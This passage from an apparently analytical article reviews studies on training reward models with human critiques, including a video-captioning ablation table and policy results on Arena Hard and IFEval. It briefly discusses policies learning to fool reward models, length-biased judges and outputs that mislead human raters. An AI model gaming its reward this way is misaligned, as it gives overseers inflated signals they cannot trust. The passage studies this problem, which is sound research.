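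*R-Align* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about reward models that make the right choice for the wrong reasons. Its training method checks the logic of the reward models' critiques as well as their choices, and the paper reports that policies trained on the resulting rewards were more stable and performed better.

### Critiques that have to work

The largest reported gain comes from video captioning. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model draft a detailed caption for a short video. A trained expert wrote what was wrong or missing and how to fix it, and the model revised the caption using this critique. If the result was still inaccurate, the expert rewrote the critique. This process tested each critique, because a vague one would not have produced an accurate caption.

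The researchers then trained a model on about 15,000 sets of draft, critique and revised caption. It scored the revised caption above the draft in 89.8% of test pairs, compared with 50.9% for a model trained only to write the revised captions. The critiques may not account for most of that 39-point difference, because the better model had also learned from labels showing which caption was preferred, while the other had never been trained to compare captions. The test pairs also came from the same workflow as the training data, so the better model may partly have learned to recognise what a revised caption looks like.

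A second comparison provides better evidence about the critiques themselves. The researchers deliberately damaged them in different ways and trained the model again.

| Critiques used in training | Accuracy at telling revised captions from drafts |
|---|---|
| With an error inserted | 47.1% |
| With a needed correction removed | 56.6% |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro after seeing the video | 62.0% |
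| With the fault named but no fix | 67.2% |
| Written by experts, before a second expert's review | 73.1% |
| Written by experts, after review | 89.8% |

Training on wrong critiques did more damage than training on incomplete ones, and left the model no better than chance. Review by a second expert added nearly 17 points, although reviewers could correct the captions as well as the critiques. If these results apply to text, developers who train a reward model on annotators' unchecked reasons could end up with a worse model than if they had left the reasons out.

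These experts were also unusual among annotators. The researchers accepted about 3% of more than 600 applicants, all with experience of making films, games or similar content, and trained them for a month. Experts earned a bonus when reviewers found no errors, and reviewers earned one for valid corrections. The experts' bonus gave them a reason not to approve a flawed caption to avoid writing a critique, a temptation that seems to have affected people in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

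Cen and colleagues trained their captioning models on fixed data, so these models could not search for captions that would fool the reward model. The 89.8% figure therefore measures how well the reward model recognised mistakes in ordinary drafts.

### Policies trained against these reward models

The NVIDIA, Alibaba and EnGRICH teams trained policies against their reward models. Their main experiments tested whether the policies improved overall, but did not measure how often the reward model or a person approved the policies' wrong answers.

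In NVIDIA's experiments, the policy trained with the English reward model rose from 62.4 to 87.0 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, while the one trained with the multilingual reward model reached only 69.8. The English reward model, which was more easily swayed by length, produced the higher-scoring policy. It may have been better in other ways, but an AI judge scores this benchmark, and AI judges can favour length too.

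At Alibaba, Wang and colleagues trained one policy with a reward model that had learned from human critiques and a second with a reward model that had learned only from choices. After 100 training steps, four AI judges preferred the first policy's answers 52% of the time and the second's 39%, with the rest tied. The first policy's answers were also shorter, so greater length does not explain the preference.

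Li and colleagues also trained for 100 steps, and one of their tests, IFEval, is harder to pass by being persuasive because a program checks whether each response follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit. The starting policy passed 84.8% of the prompts. Training with a reward model that had learned only from choices lowered this to 83.7%, while training with EnGRICH raised it to 87.1%. This result comes closest to showing that human reasons make a reward model harder to exploit, but the differences are small for a test of about 540 prompts, and following a word limit is very different from being right about a disputed fact.

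A run of 100 steps may also be too short for the problem to appear. In the first numerical example, written reasons still looked helpful at β = 0.2 but harmful at β = 0.1. The Alibaba researchers saw something similar with the model they had trained to predict the bonus for good critiques. It became less accurate as the reward model's critiques changed during training, unless they kept updating it against human critiques. They could reuse the same human critiques because the responses being critiqued stayed the same. But a policy keeps producing new responses, so people would have to keep writing new critiques, and the later ones would concern the outputs most likely to mislead them.
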